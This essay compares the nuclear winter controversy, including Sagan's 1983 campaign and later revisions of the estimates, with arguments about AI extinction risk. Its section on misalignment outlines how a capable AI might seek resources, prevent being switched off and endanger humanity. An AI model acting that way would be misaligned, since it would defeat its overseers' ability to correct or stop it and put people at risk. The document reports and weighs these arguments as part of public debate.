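# Nuclear winter as an analogy in arguments about AI existential risk

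## What nuclear winter is and why it comes up in arguments about AI

Nuclear winter is the prolonged cooling, darkness and crop failure that smoke would cause if nuclear weapons set cities on fire. Atmospheric scientists proposed the idea in the early 1980s. Its name and first widely known estimates come from a 1983 paper in Science called TTAPS, after its authors' initials (Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan). No war has tested the prediction. People now cite nuclear winter in other arguments, including the one over whether artificial intelligence could end humanity. Some critics of that fear cite it as alarmism presented as science, while some people who hold the fear cite it as a sound warning that helped end an arms race.

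### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, traces the hypothesized chain of physical steps from the explosion to the food supply.

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave puts out some of the flames, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires, and the smouldering rubble can flare up later. How the fires develop then depends largely on fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit area of a city. If the fuel load is high and the weather is favourable, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, with a powerful column of hot air rising from the middle. With less to burn, the wind is more likely to push the fire forward in a line.

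The fires produce soot, dark particles that absorb sunlight and are also called black carbon. Researchers measure it in teragrams (Tg), each equal to one million tonnes. Soot's effect on the climate depends heavily on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks. Soot can stay in the stratosphere for years because this layer lies above the rain and its air, which gets warmer with height, mixes very little up and down. A strong enough fire can push some soot there directly. Soot can also rise further through self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the soot, the soot warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the smoke with it.

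From there the smoke spreads around the globe and less sunlight reaches the ground. Once the smoke is thick enough, adding more makes less and less difference. Land cools fast but the oceans cool slowly, so some of the disturbance could outlast the smoke by decades. Rainfall also changes, and the ozone layer thins. Crops then fail for lack of warmth and light, even in countries that had no part in the war. Tegmark (2015), a physicist at MIT, reproduces a 2007 simulation of a full-scale war that puts 150 Tg of smoke into the upper troposphere. In it, much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China cools by about 20°C for the first two summers.

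Nobody has observed the whole chain of events. The bombs of 1945 burned two cities, and it remains unclear whether they affected the global environment. Researchers therefore rely on wildfires, volcanic eruptions and past famines, which the National Academies regard as useful but imperfect stand-ins. Each is a partial test, an event that lets researchers check one step of a predicted catastrophe without the whole of it happening. A person can accept some steps and doubt others. They might agree that soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, for instance, but doubt that modern cities would send enough of it up there. The 2025 review committee stresses that uncertainty grows with every step, and it gave no numerical estimate of its own for the outcome.

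### AI existential risk and misalignment

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who worry about it describe several ways it could happen. The most relevant here is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and have only partial control over what the training produces. Nate Soares, who argues that the technology is on course to kill everyone, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and already do things nobody asked for. That may be only a curiosity in a weak system, but the worry is about a system far more capable than any person. Whatever its goal, such a system would probably do better with more resources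 and with nobody able to switch it off. People need those resources and would want to be able to switch it off, so the system could be a danger to them without hating them. A column in Vox compares this to road building, in which humans have driven species to extinction by paving over their habitat, with no ill will towards the animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of this view, adds that there may be no second attempt. Ben Landau-Taylor, who does not share the fear, summarizes Yudkowsky's position in a 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. In his summary, a sufficiently intelligent machine would exterminate humanity by default unless its makers aligned its goals completely on the first try.

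Each step of this argument can also be disputed. Training might not give a system stable goals of its own, such a capable system might not be built soon, and people might notice the danger and stop it. Vox compares the two controversies and finds that researchers disagree heatedly about whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, but are still much closer to one another than AI experts are. Some AI experts think extinction is a real possibility, while others see no reason to worry at all.

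### How people use the comparison

Sceptics use nuclear winter as an example of alarmist advocacy presented as science. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes this argument most fully. He places nuclear winter in a series of predicted technological apocalypses that includes overpopulation and resource depletion, with AI as the latest. In his telling, activist-scientists built speculative models to frighten world leaders, and the models did badly when tested against real smoke. (The charge of advocacy is as old as the hypothesis, which Sagan took to a mass-market Sunday magazine two months before TTAPS appeared.) Landau-Taylor concedes that every prediction of doom needs evaluating on its merits, so his list cannot by itself refute the case about AI. It does provide a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is, and none of the apocalypses in his class has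 happened so far.

People who fear AI use nuclear winter in the opposite way, as an example of a sound warning that changed policy. The obvious example is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that, as Time reports, warns about both nuclear war and superintelligent AI. Its *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) honoured eight people for discovering and popularising nuclear winter, on the ground that their science helped persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to cut their arsenals. The institute did not bring AI into that case. Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, links the two more closely in his 2015 paper. He credits the nuclear winter researchers with the same influence, and he ends by naming nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI as technologies that humanity should aim to get right the first time. But he leaves the reader to draw the inference from one to the other,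 and most of what he writes there about AI concerns computers setting off a nuclear war by accident.

The sceptics are judging the science, while the advocates are judging its effect on governments. Whether a warning is accurate and whether it persuades a president are separate questions, so somebody could consistently believe that the early models overstated the cold and that they helped to shrink the arsenals. That combination would suit neither camp, because the sceptic would have to admit that an overstated alarm did some good, and the advocate could no longer cite the arms cuts as a sign that the alarm was accurate.

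Some writers also use the analogy descriptively, leaving both questions aside. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack say it is misleading to equate AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. They think the better model is the uncertain and complicated way a nuclear winter would spread through global systems, and their examples of AI harms are disinformation, polarisation and fake media. Nuclear winter here stands for a *kind* of harm, so the comparison would work equally well if the climate models were wrong.

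Explicit comparisons of this sort are rare. Nuclear analogies for AI are common, but most concern the bomb, deterrence or treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She sorts them under the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Nuclear winter is not among her themes, but this is only weak evidence that the comparison is rare, because her search terms (such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation") were not designed to find it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas, has a table of 55 analogies for AI that includes nuclear weapons, as an example of a critical strategic asset, but not nuclear winter.

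Individual works fit the pattern. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapt the logic of mutual assured destruction to argue that rival states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's attempt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses arms control as its main analogy, partly because people who work on AI already share intuitions about deterrence. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of AI figures signed in 2023 compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, rather than nuclear winter. Sceptics criticised that comparison. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, complains of "two terrifying analogies".

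Even writers with good reason to use nuclear winter as an analogy often don't. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis dismisses AI existential risk as the latest in a series of false panics. He lists the population bomb and peak oil but not nuclear winter, and he considers global nuclear war the one real existential threat that technology has produced. On the other side, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, uses an approaching asteroid as his comparison. Nuclear winter is thus a minor analogy in this debate. The analogy still deserves attention because it concerns a scientific forecast of catastrophe, whereas the analogies with treaties and deterrence concern what states do about a weapon whose power nobody doubts.

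### What the comparison would have to share with its target

Analogies have a modest effect on what people want done. The Institute for Law & AI survey cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law and order, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which gave more weight to public-health-style remedies.

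Hatz defends nuclear analogies against the common complaint that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She argues that even without close similarity, a comparison can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, or make it possible to discuss a bold proposal. She is right, but people usually use nuclear winter more ambitiously, to argue that the alarm about AI is probably false or that heeding it would probably do good. Those arguments work only if the two cases are alike in the ways that produced the earlier result. The four most important respects are the kind of evidence, the incentives of the people giving the warning, the kind of prediction, and the route from warning to policy.

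If the early nuclear winter models were wrong, the cause was a particular assumption, such as how much soot fires would produce or how long it would stay aloft. Such errors, and any successes the models had, bear on AI only if the case for AI existential risk relies on similar evidence or reasoning. Parts of the nuclear winter theory can be tested, since researchers can measure a city's fuel load and track smoke from wildfires. The misalignment argument concerns the goals and abilities of systems that nobody has built yet. The behavior of present systems is a clue, but it is far from obvious what would count as a partial test of the argument.

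Incentives matter because a listener may reasonably discount a warning that profits the person who gives it. Landau-Taylor accuses the nuclear winter scientists of a political motive, saying they wanted disarmament and produced models to support it. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* also says that institutional interests have shaped the research, and it traces the work of independent scientists to their concern about the arms race. With AI, the suspected motive is often commercial. The signatories of the 2023 statement included Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, builds the technology, and Lewis, in the CSIS piece, accuses companies and commentators of using apocalypse to win attention. The TTAPS scientists did not build bombs, so a finding that they exaggerated for political ends would be little evidence that AI executives exaggerate for commercial ones.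 It would be more relevant to campaigners who want the technology stopped.

Nuclear winter is also a conditional prediction, a claim about what would follow if some event happened, and it cannot fail unless that event happens. No large nuclear war has taken place, so the absence of a nuclear winter is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. Only the partial tests can provide such evidence. The case about AI mixes conditional predictions with ordinary forecasts. "If anyone builds a superhuman system with today's methods, it will kill us" is conditional, while "Somebody will build one within ten years" is a forecast that will be wrong if ten years pass without such a system. A critic who says that the predicted doom never arrived therefore has a point only against forecasts whose dates have passed.

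Advocates of the analogy have the most left to show about how a warning would lead to policy. In the Future of Life Institute's account, the nuclear winter warning had to reach two leaders, Reagan and Gorbachev, who each commanded an arsenal he could agree to reduce, and fewer warheads would mean less smoke. The works that Hatz reviews describe a different situation for AI, in which private companies dominate development, software is hard to monitor, and there is no consensus about the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. The remedy is also disputed. Yudkowsky wants treaties against building powerful systems, enforced by acts of war if necessary, and Vox notes that many readers found this proposal outrageous. So even if nuclear winter did help to reduce the arsenals, someone who hopes to repeat that success with AI would need to say who the equivalents of Reagan and Gorbachev are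 and what they would agree to cut.

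## Carl Sagan's 1983 campaign and the charge of advocacy

People who call nuclear winter advocacy are usually thinking of Carl Sagan's campaign in the autumn of 1983. Sagan, a Cornell astronomer made famous by his television series Cosmos, announced the theory in a Sunday magazine and told the superpowers what to do about it before the scientific paper came out. Critics tend to treat three complaints as one: that the publicity came before the publication, that Sagan's policy conclusions went further than the model justified, and that he and his colleagues had a political motive. These complaints differ in how well the evidence supports them and in how strongly they count against people who warn about AI.

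### From ozone to smoke

The idea came up almost by accident. In 1982 Ambio, an environmental journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, was preparing a special issue on nuclear war and asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. The usual worry at the time was damage to the ozone layer. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that Crutzen and his colleague John Birks found a war would do little such damage, because the superpowers had been replacing their largest bombs with smaller ones that would send less nitrogen oxide high into the stratosphere. While working on this they thought of smoke, and a quick calculation suggested that it could absorb a large part of the sunlight. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that Crutzen and Birks predicted famine and disease but did not try to calculate the temperature change.

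The TTAPS team supplied the temperatures. Several of them had come to the problem from planetary science. Sagan's magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1983) describes how the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm and measured the ground cooling while the dusty air above it warmed. Sagan and two colleagues then applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. This was only a partial test of their method, because volcanic dust absorbs much less sunlight than soot does. Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, read Crutzen and Birks, realised that the lost sunlight implied severe cold, and coined the name "nuclear winter".

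From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the findings. Comments on the draft led to changes. Michael MacCracken, who worked on the problem at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, later told Martin that the baseline war had originally been 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). The revised draft corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and halved the baseline war to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same.

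In the same month, the organisers of a forthcoming conference on the subject hired a public-relations firm, Porter & Novelli, whose campaign eventually cost $100,000. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took these details from an interview that the firm's chairman gave to a science writers' journal.

Sagan's article appeared in Parade on 30 October. The conference opened in Washington the next day, with about 600 people attending and a television link to scientists in Moscow. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that disarmament enthusiasts applauded and expected new recruits. In November Sagan told an overflow audience at Harvard that you can win a nuclear war "for two weeks, until the Nuclear Winter grabs you", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sagan On Nukes* (1983). He also wrote a long essay on strategy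 for Foreign Affairs while the TTAPS paper was still in press. Science published the paper on 23 December under the title *Nuclear winter*.

### The 5,000-megaton war and the 100-megaton war

To estimate the smoke, the TTAPS authors multiplied four things: the area that would catch fire, its fuel load, the share of that fuel that would burn, and the share of the burned material that would turn into smoke. The Foreign Affairs essay, Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, gives the figures for cities in the baseline war. Fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner city, consuming 100 kilograms of material per square metre, of which 1.1% rises as smoke. They also burn 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, at 15 kilograms per square metre and 3.6%. That works out at about 13 Tg of smoke from the inner cities and 124 Tg from the suburbs. The total for the baseline war, including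 fires outside the cities, was 225 Tg. (These are figures for all smoke, of which soot is only a part.)

The paper then calculated how much the smoke would cool the Earth. It assumed that the smoke and dust would spread evenly over the whole Northern Hemisphere at once. Its climate model was one-dimensional, so it tracked light, heat and particles up and down through the atmosphere but left out horizontal movement.

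In the baseline war, sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. The average land temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to −23°C after three weeks and took about three months to get back above freezing. People often mistake −23°C for the size of the drop, which Sagan put at roughly 40°C.

The authors were most surprised by the result for a much smaller war, in which all 100 megatons fell on cities. Sagan told Parade readers that such a war would bring cold and dark "almost as severe" as in the baseline war.

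| | Baseline war | City-only war |
|---|---|---|
| Total explosive yield | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Share of yield on urban or industrial targets | 20% | 100% |
| Share of burned inner-city material that becomes smoke | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Time below freezing | about three months | about two months |

The two wars differ greatly in megatons but much less in the burning of cities, which causes most of the cooling. Reason calculated that the baseline war involved about 2,000 explosions over cities, only twice as many as the city-only war. The paper also assumed that three times as much of the burned inner-city material would become smoke in the smaller war. The surprising result therefore came partly from the physics and partly from the paper's assumptions.

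Sagan argued from these runs that there was a threshold at about 100 Tg of smoke, above which minor effects on the climate would quickly become severe. He thought a few hundred explosions over cities could produce that much smoke, and he put the corresponding threshold for the world's arsenal at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then had around 18,000 strategic warheads between them, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds. He therefore called for a cut of more than 90%, so that no accident, miscalculation or "madness in high office" could cause a nuclear winter.

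### How the estimates moved

Other groups soon redid the work with better models. Scouras and colleagues report that critics faulted TTAPS for using a one-dimensional model, ignoring climate feedbacks, and poorly treating scavenging, the process by which rain and snow remove smoke from the air. Scouras and colleagues list several studies from the period as consistent with TTAPS and several others as predicting milder effects, and both sets include papers by MacCracken.

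The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, issued its own study in December 1984, usually cited as 1985. Its committee called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought the effects were about as likely to be worse than its baseline case as they were to be milder.

In 1985 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published a large international assessment. It examined a war of about 6,000 megatons and concluded that the effects of the smoke depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the fighting. This agreed with Sagan's argument that governments should worry more about the number of warheads than about total megatons. But Martin cites the SCOPE volume among the later works that discounted or qualified Sagan's sharp threshold, and two of the volume's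 authors, Turco and Thomas Ackerman, were also TTAPS authors.

The best-known revision came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had modelled nuclear winter from early on. In 1986, in the same journal that had carried Sagan's essay, they concluded that "nuclear autumn" better described the likely effects. Critics seized on the phrase, but Thompson and Schneider disputed that they had rejected the basic points about nuclear winter. The TTAPS group's own revision, published in 1990, also gave a milder average cooling than their original baseline.

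These revisions should not have surprised Sagan, who had written in Foreign Affairs that a three-dimensional calculation might reduce the cooling by some 30%, because winds would carry the smoke away from the latitudes where the war took place. A nuclear "autumn" made extinction much less plausible, but mass hunger was still quite possible. Agricultural scientists had estimated for Sagan that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States.

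### The critics and the replies

By 1986 the argument had turned bitter. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of MIT, whom Sagan had thanked along with the physicist Edward Teller for discussing or reviewing a draft of the Foreign Affairs essay, called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on WattsUpWithThat, a blog that is itself scathing about the theory.

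The technical objections were more useful than the insults. Reason's article, which also called TTAPS brilliant, set out several. Smoke could not spread evenly over a hemisphere instantly, and any gap in the cloud would let in much more sunlight. The explosions would probably happen over days or weeks, so temperatures would not fall as far. Rain would remove much of the smoke, and the oceans would keep warming the land. TTAPS did discuss the oceans in its text, but Martin says most readers missed this because the tables and abstract featured the extreme temperatures over land.

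S. Fred Singer, a physicist who had earlier disputed the claim that supersonic aircraft would badly damage the ozone layer, questioned nuclear winter in Nature in August 1984. Some critics pointed to volcanoes, which have put huge amounts of dust into the air without causing a deep freeze. The proponents replied that soot absorbs far more sunlight than volcanic dust. The critics were at a disadvantage because, as Martin notes, they had not built their own models and could only find fault with existing ones.

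Russell Seitz, then at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the most damaging attack. In The National Interest, and then in a version for the Wall Street Journal, he called TTAPS "worst-case analysis run amok", claimed that it had sidestepped peer review, and quoted eminent physicists who disparaged it. Turco and his colleagues defended the paper's review and pointed to other studies that had confirmed its results, but they also attacked Seitz personally. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that both claims appeared to be wrong.

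Martin then wrote to the physicists to ask whether the quotations were accurate, which nobody else seems to have done. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Richard Feynman could not remember. Freeman Dyson, whom Seitz had quoted as calling TTAPS "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", said that the quotation was not correct, though he could not prove it. Victor Weisskopf did not recall saying that the science was terrible, but wrote that he might have called it "unreliable" and still thought it was. The TTAPS team had told the Wall Street Journal that Weisskopf forcefully denied the remark, so each side had slanted the physicists' testimony in its own favour.

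### Publicity before publication

Nobody disputes that the Parade article appeared 54 days before the paper in Science. During that time, the public had a terrifying conclusion that most scientists could not check. The hiring of the public-relations firm is more awkward, because the organisers committed themselves to a campaign in the same month that the reviewers met, before they could know how well the findings would hold up.

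The stronger charge, that Sagan and his colleagues avoided review, is much less convincing. Almost 100 scientists had examined the work in April, and a leading journal had accepted it. Sagan did exaggerate how much agreement the review had produced. In Parade he wrote that only "arguments on points of detail" remained, which proved untrue over the next three years. In Foreign Affairs he wrote that a special panel of the National Academy of Sciences had reached similar conclusions, apparently referring to the panel whose report came out a year later. The complaint about timing is therefore fair, but it concerns the scientists' conduct and gives little reason to think they had the temperatures wrong.

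### Policy conclusions stronger than the model

This charge is the best supported, and the threshold is the clearest example. The call for a 90% cut depended on the figure of 500 to 2,000 warheads, which depended on a few runs of a one-dimensional model. Martin points out that the city-only war misled readers into thinking that any war of 100 megatons would cause a nuclear winter, whereas any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. He also remarks that a sharp threshold is convenient for anyone who wants to argue for reducing arsenals below it.

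Sagan's handling of the 30% correction is also hard to defend. He told his readers that winds would probably moderate the cold, then left this out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He did the same with some effects that might have prolonged the cold, so he was not simply picking whatever helped his case. But a margin of safety is a policy choice, and he built it into what he presented as the scientific finding.

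Sagan called extinction a "real possibility" in Parade, based on a companion paper in Science by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others, including Sagan. According to Martin, extinction came up only in the companion paper's summary and conclusion, with no precise explanation of how everyone would die. He offers Tasmania as a counterexample, an island far to the south with plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to get its modest population through a failed harvest.

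In Parade, Sagan admitted that he and his colleagues might have left out something important and that the true effects might be more modest. He defended his position by asking which mistake would be the cautious one to make with billions of lives at stake. Martin sees this as a disagreement about the burden of proof. The proponents thought they had to show that the worst might happen, while the critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. Sagan's argument is a good reason to reduce arsenals and fund more research, but it does not establish how many warheads are safe. He had opened the Foreign Affairs essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and his threshold did not meet them.

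### Political motive

Landau-Taylor's accusation that the scientists wanted disarmament is true of Sagan, who was open about it. He had helped write the passage on nuclear arms in President Carter's farewell address. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that in the early 1980s he told the planners of a space probe that he would be too busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust" to do much for them. Martin thinks the strength of the peace movement at the time helps explain why scientists studied nuclear winter at all and why the press was so receptive.

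The political motive explains much less about the calculation. Crutzen and Birks set out to study ozone and came across the smoke problem while doing so. Three of the TTAPS authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration and dropped his objections only after a call from Sagan. Their careers would have been safer without the paper. According to a writer who knew all five authors, Sagan, who had the most obvious political motive, was not a major scientific contributor to it.

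Sagan's opponents also had political commitments. Many supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, and Teller had promoted it. If a modest nuclear exchange could ruin the climate, a shield that let some missiles through would be of little use. But people with different politics could take the science seriously and draw opposite lessons from it. Reason magazine argued that nuclear winter would make missile defence and fallout shelters more urgent. The Pentagon, which had every reason to be unsympathetic, told Congress in 1985 that the possible climatic effects strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and concluded that the way to prevent it was to maintain deterrence.

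A scientist's motives are a good reason to check a result, and other scientists did check this one. They found that it overstated the cooling but that the basic mechanism was sound, which nobody could have worked out from Sagan's opinions about disarmament.

### The same charges against warnings about AI

Warnings about AI attract similar complaints. The best-known warning is still the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many academics signed the non-profit's statement.

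A blunter warning came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. In a thread on X, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Both men said that current models do not pose this danger; they fear much more capable successors.

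In one respect the complaint about publicity applies more strongly here than it did to Sagan. His readers waited less than eight weeks for a paper whose calculations other groups could repeat with different assumptions, which is how the estimates came down. No model like that paper's underlies the 2023 statement or Hubinger's 10%, which is a personal judgement. However, Coxon's claim was mainly about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger was in a good position to confirm it. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified.

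The 2023 signatories proposed hardly any policy, so they cannot have gone far beyond their evidence on it. Coxon goes further, suggesting agreements between companies to slow down and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Unlike Sagan's 90% cut, these proposals do not depend on getting a particular number right, since somebody who put the risk at 3% could still favour a pause. They do depend on the danger being close. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The nuclear winter prediction had no such date because it was conditional on a nuclear war, although Coxon's "could" makes his own prediction less definite.

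The two cases differ most in motive. Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction is good for business, because a technology that might end the world sounds worth investing in and the company building it sounds like an important place to work. Lewis at CSIS makes a similar complaint, that companies use apocalypse to win attention. The suspicion is reasonable when an executive signs a warning and then goes back to raising money.

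The suspicion that these warnings are driven by money fits Coxon badly. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with nothing to gain from a higher valuation, as he told Axios in remarks reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He is also asking for limits that would cost his old employers a great deal. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes his exit as the latest in a string of resignations by researchers worried about safety. He insisted that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt", and claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the companies are toning the fear down, the opposite of what critics suspect. That claim rests largely on his word, however, and a thread with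 more than 125 million views brings other rewards.

Hubinger is a harder case, because he still works at Anthropic. He wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Saying so would be a strange way to attract customers, but it might well attract researchers who want to work on an unsolved problem, so some of the suspicion about recruitment remains.

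Sagan's group did not build nuclear weapons, so listeners had to allow for the group's politics but not for a financial stake in the weapons. Many people who warn about AI have a financial stake in it. They gain if investors think the technology is powerful, but lose if governments think it is too dangerous to sell. A listener who knows that someone works for an AI company therefore still can't tell whether to adjust that person's estimate of the risk up or down.

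Coxon's former colleagues also have to explain why they keep building the technology, a question the TTAPS scientists never faced. Coxon says they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. They may sincerely believe this, but a sceptic can fairly point out that the belief also lets them keep their jobs.

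## Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 essay and the list of failed apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, has only a few lines on the accusation that activists built the nuclear winter models. Most of the essay is a history. Landau-Taylor asks why people in the West have spent a century expecting their own inventions to destroy them, and he treats AI as the latest of these inventions.

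### A century of expected doom

Landau-Taylor writes that earlier Christian movements expected Christ to end the world and a utopia to follow. Victorian intellectuals worried that industrial civilization would end when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. Fear of a technological apocalypse first reached a mass audience after the First World War, when writers and politicians began to warn that the next war's weapons might destroy civilization. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war.

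Civilization survived the war when it came. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Most thinkers nevertheless felt that the pessimists had been right. After 1945, instead of fearing an unknown weapon at an unknown date, people expected a particular technology to destroy civilization within their lifetimes.

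The predicted cause of catastrophe kept changing. People first feared the blast of nuclear bombs. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb", whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and for a decade or two many people thought a war would irradiate the whole planet. Nobody ever built a cobalt bomb, and nuclear winter replaced this fear in the 1980s. Meanwhile, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added exhausted resources and poisonous pollution. By the late 1980s, fear of global warming was replacing fear of pollution.

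Landau-Taylor accuses activist-scientists of building the nuclear winter models to frighten world leaders. He adds that smoke from Kuwaiti oil wells and Canadian forests later showed the models to be wrong, and that Ehrlich went on to help organise the nuclear winter campaign. Ehrlich's involvement supports Landau-Taylor's argument by suggesting that some people are drawn to predicting disaster. But it also means that two items on the list are not fully independent, so they should count as less than two separate cases.

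In Landau-Taylor's account, each popular apocalypse develops in much the same way. Intellectuals describe a process that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually correct. Enough global warming, for example, would kill everybody. A few of them then write vivid scenarios in which the disaster happens within a decade or two. The arguments at this stage are looser, although careful writers label the scenarios as models or illustrations. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenarios without the labels. When the apocalypse hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

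Nuclear winter fits the first half of this pattern well, since Crutzen and Birks's cautious calculation came a year before Sagan's article in Parade. It fits the second half badly, because even if the public lost interest, as it may have, the scientists, including the TTAPS authors, kept working on the problem and revised the numbers.

With AI, the basic fear is much older than the technology. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had robots exterminating humanity in 1920. What Yudkowsky and his allies added, Landau-Taylor thinks, was intellectual authority for the claim that such machines are coming soon. He grants that the movement's leading thinkers still qualify what they say. When readers took *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, as a prediction of doom in that year, its authors added a note saying that 2027 was only their single most likely date for human-level AI and that their median estimates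 ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates at all. Landau-Taylor finds this caution a little too convenient, because the careful thinkers can never be wrong in public while they lend their authority to people who leave the caveats out. (He also dismisses the movement's quantitative forecasts as "garbage in, garbage out".)

His concession that each prediction must be judged on its merits goes further than the usual disclaimer. Near the end he agrees with the writers of the 1920s that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and he does not know whether people should fear a technological apocalypse in five years or five hundred. He wants a complete argument for doom with no critical step missing. That is reasonable, but the history doesn't show whether the argument about AI meets this standard. Someone who can check every step doesn't need to know about cobalt bombs, so the list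 matters only to people who must decide how seriously to take an alarm they can't check.

### Whether nuclear war belongs on the list

James Lewis of CSIS, another sceptic, also treats the fear of AI as just the latest panic, but he uses different examples. He recalls a 1964 New Republic article announcing an age of famine, and writers in the early 1970s who thought the planet, which now holds eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. But he does not count nuclear war as a false alarm. He says a war with thousands of warheads would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed whole economies, and that the danger has shrunk only because governments dismantled so many weapons.

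Lewis thinks this one real danger produced the imaginary ones. After 1945, films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla* taught audiences to expect uncontrolled science to kill them, and people now apply the same plot to AI. Landau-Taylor, by contrast, counts nuclear doom among the false alarms. Some of the disagreement is about words. Lewis calls the deaths of hundreds of millions an existential catastrophe, whereas Landau-Taylor says that a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people and still be just another devastating war in the history books.

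The exception is a problem for Lewis's argument. The nuclear catastrophe hasn't happened either, so he can't be exempting it on its record. He exempts it because he understands how the bombs would do the damage. That is a good reason, but it means judging the danger on its merits, which he doesn't do for AI. He calls the fear of AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and spends the rest of the piece explaining why people believe it.

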